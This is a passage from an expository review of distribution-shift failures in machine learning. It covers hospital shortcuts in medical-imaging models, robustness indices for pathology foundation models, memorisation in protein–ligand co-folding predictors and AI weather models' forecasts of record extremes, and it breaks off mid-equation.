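Adding training images from hospitals where the marker is uninformative can help. If these made up more than about 22% of the training images, the marker would match the label less than 85% of the time overall, and the shadow would become the better predictor. This could still fail if the network can detect which hospital an image came from, because it could then rely on the marker at the first hospital and the shadow at the others.

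Even in a large and varied collection, an image's source may still be linked to its label. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour samples, draws on more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer. Any image feature that reveals the site code therefore also reveals the cancer type.

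### Many models with the same score

In the marker example, the model that scores best at the first hospital is not the one that works best elsewhere. A model can also go wrong when following the marker gives it no advantage at the first hospital. If the marker matched the label only 85% of the time, a classifier that followed the marker would be as accurate there as one that followed the shadow. At the second hospital, the marker classifier would score 50% and the shadow classifier 85%.

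*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training setting. Developers often treat these models as interchangeable, but the models may behave quite differently in use. Which one a developer gets can depend on arbitrary factors, such as the random numbers that set a network's starting weights.

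One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in the epidemic, while almost everybody is still susceptible, the number of infections grows in proportion to

e^((β − 1/D)t)

where t is the time in days. Early case counts therefore reveal the difference β − 1/D but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well. If nobody changes their behaviour, though, the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%. More early data of the same kind would hardly help a hospital decide how many beds it needs. A separate measurement of how long people stay infectious would settle the question.

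D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. The copies had almost the same accuracy on the ordinary test set but differed more on artificially damaged images. The Camelyon17 tissue networks are a more extreme case, since they did equally well on images from familiar hospitals but very differently on images from a new one.

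The distinction matters when developers try to fix a model. If the procedure is underspecified, they can look for a model that does better on other data without losing accuracy on the original test. In the marker example, a model that ignores the marker scores 10 points lower on the original test, so anyone who selects models by that score will reject it. Training several copies can help distinguish the two cases. If the copies agree on the original test but differ widely on other data, the procedure is underspecified. If they all fail in the same way on other data, the training data probably favour a shortcut, though the network's design could also steer every copy towards the same rule.

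### Chest X-ray models that learned the hospital

The 2018 pneumonia study is an early medical example. The pneumonia label was so much more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH that the hospital was a strong clue. To measure this, Zech and colleagues ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images. This ranking gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

A network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the same test set. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, about the same as networks trained at one hospital had scored on that hospital's patients. The combined score was higher because it also included comparisons between ill patients from Mount Sinai and healthy patients from the NIH, and a network can get most of those right by recognising the hospital.

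Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from each site. Geirhos and colleagues describe one clue, a metal token that appears on a hospital's scans. The images therefore contained enough information to identify the hospital, but the pneumonia network might not have been using it.

Zech and colleagues tested this by changing how common pneumonia was at each hospital. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When the two hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana, which it had not seen in training, as on familiar ones. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network scored higher on familiar X-rays but not on those from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network was using the hospital as a clue, because the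 researchers had changed little except the link between hospital and disease.

The shortcut inflated the network's score but didn't make the network useless. In Indiana, the network trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.756 for the one trained only on Mount Sinai data and 0.725 for the one trained only on NIH data. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the ranking of the three networks could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that pooling the hospitals' data made performance in Indiana worse.

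The problem was more extreme for COVID-19 detectors. Early in the pandemic, developers often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so every difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. In the marker example, this would mean raising the marker's reliability from 95% to 100%, so that no evidence from the lungs could outweigh it.

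DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined such detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their networks did extremely well on held-out images from the collections used in training but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Maps of which parts of an image influenced the predictions suggested that the networks relied partly on text markers and the edges of the image.

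### The Robustness Index for tissue models

More recent work on shortcuts examines models that read microscope slides. Laboratories stain thin slices of tissue and scan them, and the colours and textures of the images vary with the laboratory's procedure and the scanner. Many developers now start with a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on a great many small tissue images, usually without diagnoses. The network turns each image into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A developer can then train a small classifier on the embeddings to make a particular diagnosis.

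Images that the network represents in a similar way have embeddings that lie close together. Researchers can therefore check whether an image's nearest neighbours tend to show the same disease or come from the same hospital. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, turned this comparison into the Robustness Index:

Robustness Index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same medical centre

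The index is the number of neighbours with the same cancer type as an image divided by the number from the same centre. Both are counted among the 50 nearest to each image and summed over all images before dividing. If an average image has 30 neighbours with its cancer type and 25 from its centre, the index is 1.2. A value above 1 means that cancer type shapes the neighbourhoods more than the centre does.

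de Jong and colleagues tested ten public foundation models on 2,000 images from TCGA, covering five cancer types and five centres. Only one model, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. Newer versions were not always better. UNI2-h improved on UNI, with 0.93 against 0.88, but Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the original Phikon's 0.84. Simple classifiers trained on the embeddings identified the centre correctly for 93% to 99% of the images, while their accuracy on cancer type was between 69% and 83%.

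The original index has a drawback. A neighbour with the same cancer type and the same centre adds one to both counts, which pushes the ratio towards 1 without showing which similarity brought the images together. PathoROB, a larger benchmark by Kömen and colleagues, leaves out these neighbours and those that share neither property. Its version of the index is

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

where SO counts neighbours with the same disease or tissue class from another centre, and OS counts neighbours of another class from the same centre. The index runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the two counts are equal. Scores on this scale are not comparable with those of de Jong and colleagues, so Virchow2's 1.2 doesn't lie above PathoROB's maximum in any meaningful sense.

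PathoROB covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Its creators tested 20 models. The scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692 (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025, *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*). *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports that extra training raised the scores of seven models from between 0.470 and 0.861 to between 0.836 and 0.909.

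An average index can hide how many images have a problem. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, ran 20 models on PathoROB's data and found that its index left out many images. On the part of the benchmark drawn from Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node tissue, PathoROB's method looks only at each image's 11 nearest neighbours. For every model, more than half of the images had no neighbour of either relevant kind among those 11, so the index excluded them. The excluded images differed between models.

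Grisi and colleagues' alternative searches outwards from each image until it finds the five nearest neighbours of each kind. It then compares the average distances:

margin = (distance to OS − distance to SO) / (distance to OS + distance to SO)

The margin is positive when an image is closer to images of the same class from another hospital than to images of the other class from the same hospital, and negative when the reverse is true. The table gives results for six of the models on Camelyon. The two accuracies come from a simple classifier that assigns each image the most common label among its neighbours.

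| Model | Accuracy on tumour or normal | Accuracy on hospital | Robustness Index | Images with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.662 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 | 99.3% |

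The two measures rank the 20 models in nearly the same order, so the index is still useful for comparing models, though less so for finding the images on which a model may fail. Virchow2 had one of the best average scores, yet for about one image in eight the hospital mattered at least as much as the tissue. Researchers also have to name the unwanted feature in advance to use either measure, so neither would detect a shortcut that nobody had thought to record.

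### Does encoding the hospital harm diagnosis?

A model can represent the hospital in its embeddings without the final diagnosis depending on it, because the classifier on top may give no weight to the features that encode the hospital. In the table, UNI and Virchow2 are almost equally good at recognising tumours, although their index values are 0.108 and 0.806 respectively.

The test itself partly causes this similarity. Both hospitals supplied tumour and normal tissue, so a tumour image from one hospital usually had other tumour images from the same hospital close by. The classifier could find the right label without comparing tissue across hospitals. Images from a third hospital would have no such neighbours. Similarly, extra training raised the index of seven models but changed this type of classifier's average accuracy on the PathoROB data by no more than half a percentage point.

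de Jong and colleagues looked at images that a nearest-neighbour classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer type, and checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. They used only breast and colon cancer, for which they had images from all five centres. If the centre made no difference, about a fifth of the misleading neighbours would have come from the same centre as the misclassified image. The share was higher for every model. For Phikon-v2, the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre in more than 95% of cases.

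These results show that the errors were linked to the hospital, but not how many of them a model that couldn't recognise the hospital would have avoided. Phikon-v2 had the lowest reported index among the ten models, yet a classifier trained on its embeddings identified the cancer type correctly 83% of the time, the best result in the study. De Jong and colleagues suspected that some of this accuracy came from recognising the centre. This is plausible because some centres supplied only three or four of the five cancer types, but only a test at new centres could confirm it.

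A nearest-neighbour classifier is a harsh test because it uses every number in the embedding to measure distance, while a trained classifier can learn to disregard some of them. But De Jong and colleagues found that images the nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because of their hospital were also more likely to be misclassified by a trained classifier. This suggests that training doesn't remove the hospital's influence, though some of these images may simply be difficult for any method. The researchers also doubt that developers can cleanly delete the hospital information afterwards, because hospitals treat different patients, so the numbers that encode the hospital probably carry some information about disease as well.

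Comparisons between models give mixed results. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amorr and Naranjo, 2025) tested eight models on 621 slides of skin tumours from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. Models whose embeddings separated the hospitals more clearly tended to be less accurate. Separation accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy when a simple method compared each slide with the average slide of each tumour type, and 35% when a trained classifier was used. With only eight models, relationships of this strength could easily arise by chance. PLIP separated the hospitals most clearly and was the least accurate, but its training images came from Twitter, and their quality could explain both results.

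Ebbert and Della Corte found that a model can encode an irrelevant feature more strongly than another model and still be more accurate. They tested whether seven models could recognise Gleason patterns, the tissue patterns that doctors use to grade prostate cancer, using one slide from each of nine patients. All seven scored roughly 20 to 27 percentage points lower on new slides than on new parts of familiar slides. But HistoEncoder, whose embeddings revealed most clearly which slide the tissue came from, was also the most accurate on new slides, at 59.7%. Virchow2's embeddings revealed the slide less clearly, and its accuracy was 47.2%. HistoEncoder's training on prostate tissue may have given it better representations of both the disease and the individual slide. Nine slides from one hospital are weak evidence of how the models would rank in general.

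The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that changes the training data but not the embeddings. Following a procedure from PathoROB, Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish tumour from normal tissue on sets of images in which the hospital predicted the class increasingly well, from not at all to perfectly. They kept the size of the training set fixed, along with the overall share of images from each hospital and of each class. They then tested the classifiers on balanced data, where relying on the hospital no longer helped.

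They measured the share of a classifier's above-chance accuracy that was lost, averaged over the whole range of training sets, so a two-class model that falls from 60% to 50% has lost all of it, while one that falls from 95% to about 79% has lost a little over a third. Across the 20 models, those whose embeddings reflected the tissue more strongly than the hospital lost less. The rank correlation between the median margin and resistance to the shortcut was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the three datasets. PathoROB's index predicted the losses about as well. The correlation was weaker on images from hospitals outside the training data, between 0.64 and 0.85, probably because those images also differ in ways unrelated to the shortcut.

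The harm from the encoding therefore depends heavily on the data a developer uses to train the final classifier. If disease is equally common at every hospital in the training set, the hospital's identity does little to help the classifier predict disease. But when one hospital supplies most of the tumours and hospital differences dominate the embedding, the classifier can easily learn to use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting tumours.

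Even then, how well a model's embeddings identify the hospital is a poor measure of the damage. Grisi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on prostate biopsies with four models that produce one embedding for a whole slide. The hospital could be identified almost perfectly from all four models' embeddings, but their average loss of above-chance accuracy ranged from 6.5% for MOOZY to 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath. MOOZY lost the least even though its median margin was slightly negative, while PRISM, the only one with a positive median margin, lost 7.8%.

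## Do protein–ligand predictors work on complexes unlike those they were trained on?

Many drugs are small molecules that work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. A chemist who knows how a molecule sits in its pocket can see which parts to change to make it bind more tightly. Specialised models now predict this arrangement and do well on standard tests, but their success depends heavily on how closely a new case resembles one they were trained on. Researchers can measure that resemblance unusually well in this field because most of the training data come from a public archive.

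### How co-folding works

The small molecule is called a ligand, and its pose is its position, orientation and shape in the pocket. Traditional docking programs start from a known protein structure, try many poses and score each with a physics-based formula. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, Boltz and Chai-1, predict the structure of the protein and ligand together from only the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical formula.

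*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) describes two stages that most of these models share. A large network first builds a numerical description of how each part of the protein and ligand relates to every other part. Its inputs usually include an alignment, which is a set of matching sequences from related proteins. Alignments give clues to structure because parts of a protein that touch tend to change together during evolution. A smaller diffusion module then turns random noise into atomic coordinates. The noise differs each time, so repeated runs can give different poses. Researchers often generate 25 poses and keep the one with the highest confidence score.

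To judge a pose, they line up the predicted and experimental binding sites and measure how far each ligand atom is from its true position. The usual summary is the root-mean-square deviation:

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

where d₁ to dₙ are the distances for the n atoms. The standard limit for a correct pose is 2 Å (0.2 nanometres), a little more than the length of a carbon–carbon bond. But a ligand can be in the right place while the protein around it is wrong. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, therefore also required a score above 0.8 for how well the prediction reproduced the distances between ligand and protein atoms. In their data, 8.3% of predictions met the first condition but not the second.

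### Near-copies in the test set

Developers train these models on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental structures. For several models, they train on structures released up to 30 September 2021 and test on later ones. This keeps the test structures out of the training data, but not structures very similar to them. Crystallographers often deposit structures that are similar or even identical to old ones, and a drug project may produce dozens of structures of one protein with slightly different ligands. Among recent structures, Škrinjar and colleagues found 171 versions of the main protease of the COVID-19 virus, the largest group of similar complexes.

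PoseBusters, a widely used test set, has the same weakness. The blog post *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* shows eight PoseBusters structures that are nearly identical to ones deposited before 2021. Filtering by sequence or chemical formula removes only some of the near-copies. Two proteins can share less than 40% of their sequence, a common cut-off, and still bind similar ligands in the same way.

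### Success falls with similarity

Škrinjar and colleagues built a benchmark, Runs N' Poses, that measures similarity by the pose itself. It contains 2,600 complexes released after September 2021. They compared each one with earlier complexes in the PDB, using

similarity = 100 × ligand overlap × pocket coverage

Ligand overlap runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much two poses fill the same space with the same chemical features. Pocket coverage is the fraction of the test pocket that lines up with the training pocket. The similarity score is the product of the two times 100, so an overlap of 0.8 and a coverage of 0.5 give 40. Each test complex gets the score of its closest match in the training set. In PoseBusters, 87% of complexes score above 50.

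AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 all did worse on complexes less similar to their training data. According to *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, the decline is almost linear, and success rates below a similarity of 80 are clearly lower than the 80 to 90% that most co-folding papers report. On a low-similarity subset, Jang and colleagues measured success rates of 28.9% for AlphaFold 3, 27.8% for the newer ESMFold2 and 21.1% for Protenix.

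An overall average hides most of this decline. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a version of the benchmark for developers, has 2,073 complexes. Only 76 are in the lowest similarity group (0 to 20), while 1,470 score above 50. A model that failed on all 76 would lose less than 4 percentage points overall. *Pearl* (2025), which introduced another co-folding model, reports success rates on the whole benchmark of 85.2% for that model and 74.4% for AlphaFold 3, using a looser definition of success.

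The less familiar complexes don't seem to be physically harder, a possibility that also arose with the rebuilt ImageNet test set. Škrinjar and colleagues checked this with a docking program that was given the experimental protein structure and the location of the pocket, and it did about equally well at every level of similarity. The laws of binding are also the same for old and new complexes, so this is a fairly clear case of covariate shift.

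The models usually found the right pocket, even for unfamiliar complexes. In the group with similarities of 30 to 40, the average protein shared more than 60% of its sequence with its closest match in the training data. Much of the difficulty was therefore in predicting a new pose in a familiar pocket. Success still fell as similarity decreased when the researchers counted only the best of the 25 samples, so choosing better among them would not have solved the problem.

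Škrinjar and colleagues also tried copying the ligand's position from the most similar training complex and adjusting it to fit. For familiar complexes, this was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3, especially when they judged poses by RMSD alone. Nobody could use the method in practice, since finding the most similar complex requires knowing the true pose. But it shows that a model could get many of these test cases right by recalling a pose from its training data. They conclude that current models largely memorise.

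More training data of the same kind did not clearly improve predictions on unfamiliar complexes. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more PDB entries than Boltz-1, which made more of the test complexes familiar, but it was no better than Boltz-1 on complexes equally unfamiliar to both.

Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company spun out of Google DeepMind, announced that its newer system, IsoDDE, more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar complexes. IsoDDE succeeded on 50% of them and AlphaFold 3 on 23.3%, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. The steep decline in the older models is therefore not a fixed limit of the approach, although IsoDDE still failed on half of these cases. The company has disclosed little about the system's design or training, so outsiders can't tell what caused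 the improvement.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Memorisation should also show up when researchers change a familiar protein so that the old pose no longer makes sense. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein–ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) did this with CDK2, which binds ATP, the cell's energy-carrying molecule. They made three versions of the protein, each changing the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP. The first replaced them all with glycine, which has almost no side chain. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and should block the pocket. The third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

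They gave each version to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how much of the time ATP would stay bound.

| Binding site | ATP bound in simulation | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61% | All four placed ATP in the pocket |
| All glycine | 42% | All four kept much the same pose |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | Two kept ATP fully in the pocket; the others moved it but stayed close |
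| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | ATP stayed in the pocket, often overlapping other atoms |

The glycine test is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP could still bind in the simulation. The other two tests are more convincing, and their results don't depend entirely on CDK2 having been in the training data. Three of the four models also kept nearly the same pose in every version of a MEK1–ligand pair that none of the models had trained on.

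To see how common the problem was, Masters and colleagues made the same changes to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the ligands it originally placed correctly stayed within 2 Å of their old position. High confidence did little to rule out the problem. Among predictions with a confidence above 80 out of 100, 78% were within 2 Å of the experimental pose before the changes, and 42% to 52% were afterwards.

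A likely reason is that altering 11 amino acids hardly changes the alignment. The protein's closest relatives are the same as before, so a search for related sequences probably returns the same results. The model can then find the pocket by recognising the protein family, a shortcut that would nearly always have worked in the training data. The test is also somewhat unfair, because a co-folding model has to place the ligand somewhere even if it wouldn't bind. However, the model could have placed ATP loosely elsewhere on the surface.

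The models did respond to some changes in the ligand. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, making it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the binding pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, although the molecule still stayed bound 81% of the time in simulation. Boltz-1 kept it close to the pocket even after the last methyl group, when the simulation showed no binding.

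### Ligands that bind somewhere else

A similar bias affects predictions for real drugs. Most known ligands bind at a protein's orthosteric site, the main site where its natural partner binds. Allosteric ligands bind elsewhere, but co-folding models often place them in the main site.

Eva Nittinger and colleagues at AstraZeneca tested protein–ligand predictors on 16 proteins that have PDB structures with orthosteric ligands and others with allosteric ligands. *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* repeats the test with Boltz-1, which placed most of the orthosteric ligands within 2.5 Å of their true positions but most of the allosteric ones more than 10 Å away. All these structures dated from before 2021, so the models had probably trained on them. The allosteric errors may come from imbalance in the training data rather than unfamiliarity, since most of the PDB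 structures for these proteins show a ligand in the orthosteric site.

The error also appears on less familiar proteins. In *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) ran Boltz-1x on 253 complexes of G protein-coupled receptors, a large class of drug targets. They chose receptors from families missing from the model's training data. The model's top pose was within 2.5 Å of the true pose in 37% of cases, and in 55 cases it placed the ligand in the wrong pocket.

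Zhang and colleagues, unlike Škrinjar and colleagues, found that similarity to the training data was a poor guide to accuracy. The two results may be compatible, because Zhang and colleagues compared protein sequences and ligand formulas separately, rather than poses, and had already excluded the most familiar receptors. When they reran the benchmark with Boltz-2, accuracy improved mostly on the 73 complexes that had since entered its training data.

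From the sequence of the protein cereblon alone, IsoDDE located both the well-known pocket and an allosteric one that researchers had only recently discovered.

### New ligands for a familiar protein

The best evidence that co-folding can handle new ligands comes from Mac1, part of a protein from the COVID-19 virus. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) used 551 ligands whose structures the team had determined but never published. Of these structures, 489 were clear enough to test the models. Judged by RMSD alone, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 were right for about 70%, Boltz-2 for 53% and a docking program for 40%.

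Success did not depend noticeably on how much a ligand resembled those in the training data. AlphaFold 3 placed some molecules that were very different from the training ligands within 1 Å of their true positions. This should not have happened if the models could only reproduce poses for molecules in their training data.

However, the protein was familiar, since up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 molecules were in public databases before the models' training cut-offs. The new ligands also all bound in the same site, made a limited range of contacts and fell into four groups by shared chemical structure. Kim and colleagues measured similarity by chemical formula, so two ligands could count as different even if they bound in the pocket in nearly the same way. They acknowledge that the earlier structures may have raised the success rates. Boltz-2 complicates this explanation, because it did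 worse than the other two models even though it had the latest cut-off and could have trained on more Mac1 structures.

The models' predictions of the protein's shape also suggest that they relied on learned patterns. Some ligands make Mac1 change shape, twisting its backbone or opening a loop by about 8 Å. AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted 4 of the 19 twisted structures and none of the 20 open ones, but it often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the protein's shape wrong. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* describes the same mismatch in kinases, a family of enzymes that includes many drug targets.

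Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tested the effect of a familiar protein more directly. They counted the structures from each protein's family in a public collection running to 2019, then compared 50 proteins that were the only members of their family in the collection with 50 from well-represented families. When Boltz-2 received only the protein's own sequence, without an alignment, it was right for 2% of the proteins from rare families and 66% of those from common ones.

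With an alignment, its success rate rose to 46% on the rare families and stayed at 66% on the common ones. The alignment corrected 22 of the 50 rare cases and caused no new failures among them. Much of the gap therefore came from missing information that related sequences could supply. Part of the remaining 20-point gap may exist because the rare cases are harder, since a docking program that had not learned from these families also did worse on the rare ones (62% against 86%).

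Boltz-2 could have trained on every complex in this test, including those classed as "rare", because they all date from 2019 or earlier and its training data ran to June 2023. Even so, the results make it plausible that much of the success on Mac1 came from the protein being familiar, since it had hundreds of public structures. A direct test would need a similarly large set of new ligands for a protein with few earlier structures.

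Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues report an example for predictions of how strongly a ligand binds, rather than of its pose. The protein had only two earlier structures, and 643 compounds had been newly tested against it. Ranking the compounds by molecular weight gave a correlation of 0.469 with measured binding strength. Boltz-2 did worse, at 0.395, and the best model, Nesso-1, did slightly better, at 0.486.

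### Which predictions can a chemist trust?

Chemists can't use the Runs N' Poses similarity score for a new ligand, because calculating it requires the true pose. Co-folding models do give confidence scores, including ipTM, which estimates how accurately they have predicted the protein–ligand interface. On the receptors Zhang and colleagues tested, poses with an ipTM above 0.95 were correct more than 75% of the time. Allosteric ligands that the model had wrongly put in the main site always scored below 0.80.

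Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, found a better guide in how closely a model's 25 poses agree. Their CORE Score takes each pose and measures the RMSD, d, to each of its three nearest neighbours among the other 24. It counts any distance above 2 Å as 2 Å. Then

CORE Score = 1 − average of (d / 2 Å)

Suppose 20 of the poses form a tight group, each 0.4 Å from its three nearest neighbours, and the other five have no neighbour within 2 Å. The 20 contribute 0.2 each to the average and the five contribute 1 each, so the average is 0.36 and the score is 0.64. If all 25 were in the tight group, the score would be 0.8.

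Broster and colleagues calculated the CORE Score for seven models on Runs N' Poses and tested how well it separated complexes with a correct top-ranked pose from those with an incorrect one. Its mean AUC was 0.866, compared with 0.757 for ipTM and 0.771 for similarity to the training data. The top pose was correct in 96.1% of the tenth of cases with the highest CORE Scores and in 5.8% of the tenth with the lowest. In the lowest tenth by ipTM, 27.3% were still correct, so the CORE Score improved on ipTM especially in identifying failures.

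When agreement and similarity conflicted, agreement was also the better predictor of whether the top pose was correct. The top pose was correct in 82.4% of cases with high agreement but low similarity, and in only 30.7% of those with low agreement but high similarity. The exact formula for agreement matters little, since the average distance between all pairs of poses had an AUC of 0.848.

A chemist can use the ipTM score to judge whether to trust a set of poses, but it is little help in choosing among them. In about three-quarters of cases, the 25 poses were either all right or all wrong. Picking the pose with the highest ipTM succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for picking at random.

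A model can also produce the same wrong pose 25 times, particularly when it has a strong bias, such as putting every ligand in the main site. Broster and colleagues tested the score only on complexes known to exist, so their results don't show whether it would flag a wrong pose in a pocket that can no longer bind the ligand.

Even a convincing pose is poor evidence that a molecule binds. Kim and colleagues checked this on molecules that had been selected by docking for three other proteins and then tested in laboratories. AlphaFold 3's confidence separated the molecules that bound from those that didn't with AUCs of only 0.561, 0.605 and 0.464. Docking scores had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.79, even though docking is about ten thousand times faster. The comparison favoured docking because the molecules had been selected by docking.

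## Can AI weather models forecast events beyond their training record?

An AI weather model learns from a few decades of past weather. A heatwave or storm stronger than any in that period lies outside its training data, and such events often do the most damage. Nearly all of these models learn from the same public dataset, so researchers can check what they trained on. Researchers have still reached opposite conclusions about how well the models forecast record-breaking events, largely because they scored the forecasts differently.

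A typical AI weather model is trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 combines past observations with a physics-based model to estimate temperature, wind and pressure on a grid with points up to about 28 km apart. The AI model predicts the atmosphere's state six hours ahead from its current state, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step. Physics-based models also work in steps, but they calculate each one from equations of motion, which apply equally to ordinary and record-breaking storms.

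### Deleting the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested extrapolation by removing strong storms from the training data. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes fairly little compute to train, and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at the centre, so the researchers deleted every moment when the pressure was below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones, the top three grades on a five-point scale, and a quarter of the data.

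As a control, they trained another version on data with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept. For two more versions, they removed strong storms only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic. They trained each version, and one on the full data, five times from different random starting weights, for a total of 25 networks. They then tested the networks on forecasting the 20 cyclones between 2018 and 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

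Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical example. Its winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. The networks trained on data that included strong storms forecast this intensification about a day late, but nearly all their forecasts showed the pressure falling below 970 hPa. The networks trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, with the pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. Across all 20 storms, the pressure in these networks' forecasts barely fell below 980 hPa. When Sun and colleagues started them from a storm already stronger than any in their tropical training data, the networks forecast that it would weaken.

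Standard tests did not reveal the problem. The networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms. The control networks, which also lost a quarter of the data, did about as well as those trained on all of it, so the smaller dataset was not the cause.

The training data still included low pressures, because it contained many storms from outside the tropics, which often fall below 988 hPa. But those storms draw their energy from a different source, and their winds depend much less closely on central pressure, so they did not help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help, because networks trained with them but without strong western Pacific storms still forecast that western Pacific storms would intensify, often to well below 970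 hPa. For 3 of the 13 test storms in that ocean, these networks matched the ones trained on everything.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic physical balance. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds circling a cyclone approximately satisfy

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed around it, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a term for the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward effect of the circling motion and the Earth's rotation. Storms in ERA5 obey this balance. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke it, whether or not the training data had included strong storms. Since the networks with full data broke it too and still forecast strong storms, the violation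 probably doesn't explain why the others failed.

### Records for heat, cold and wind

FourCastNet is only one model, and few real events are as unfamiliar to a model as those 20 storms were to the altered versions. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real record-breaking events. A value counted as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid point and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land outside Antarctica, although a single heatwave could account for many of the heat records.

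They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), with the widest gap at short lead times. The pattern was the same in 2018.

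The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their underestimates grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. HRES underestimated the records by much less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in their training data.

### Why a good forecast looks too low on extremes

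Other researchers replied that these results would look much the same if the AI models had no cap at all. Their argument starts with the training loss, which for models of this kind is usually the squared error. If the outcome Y is uncertain, a model that forecasts the single number x has

expected squared error = (x − mean of Y)² + variance of Y

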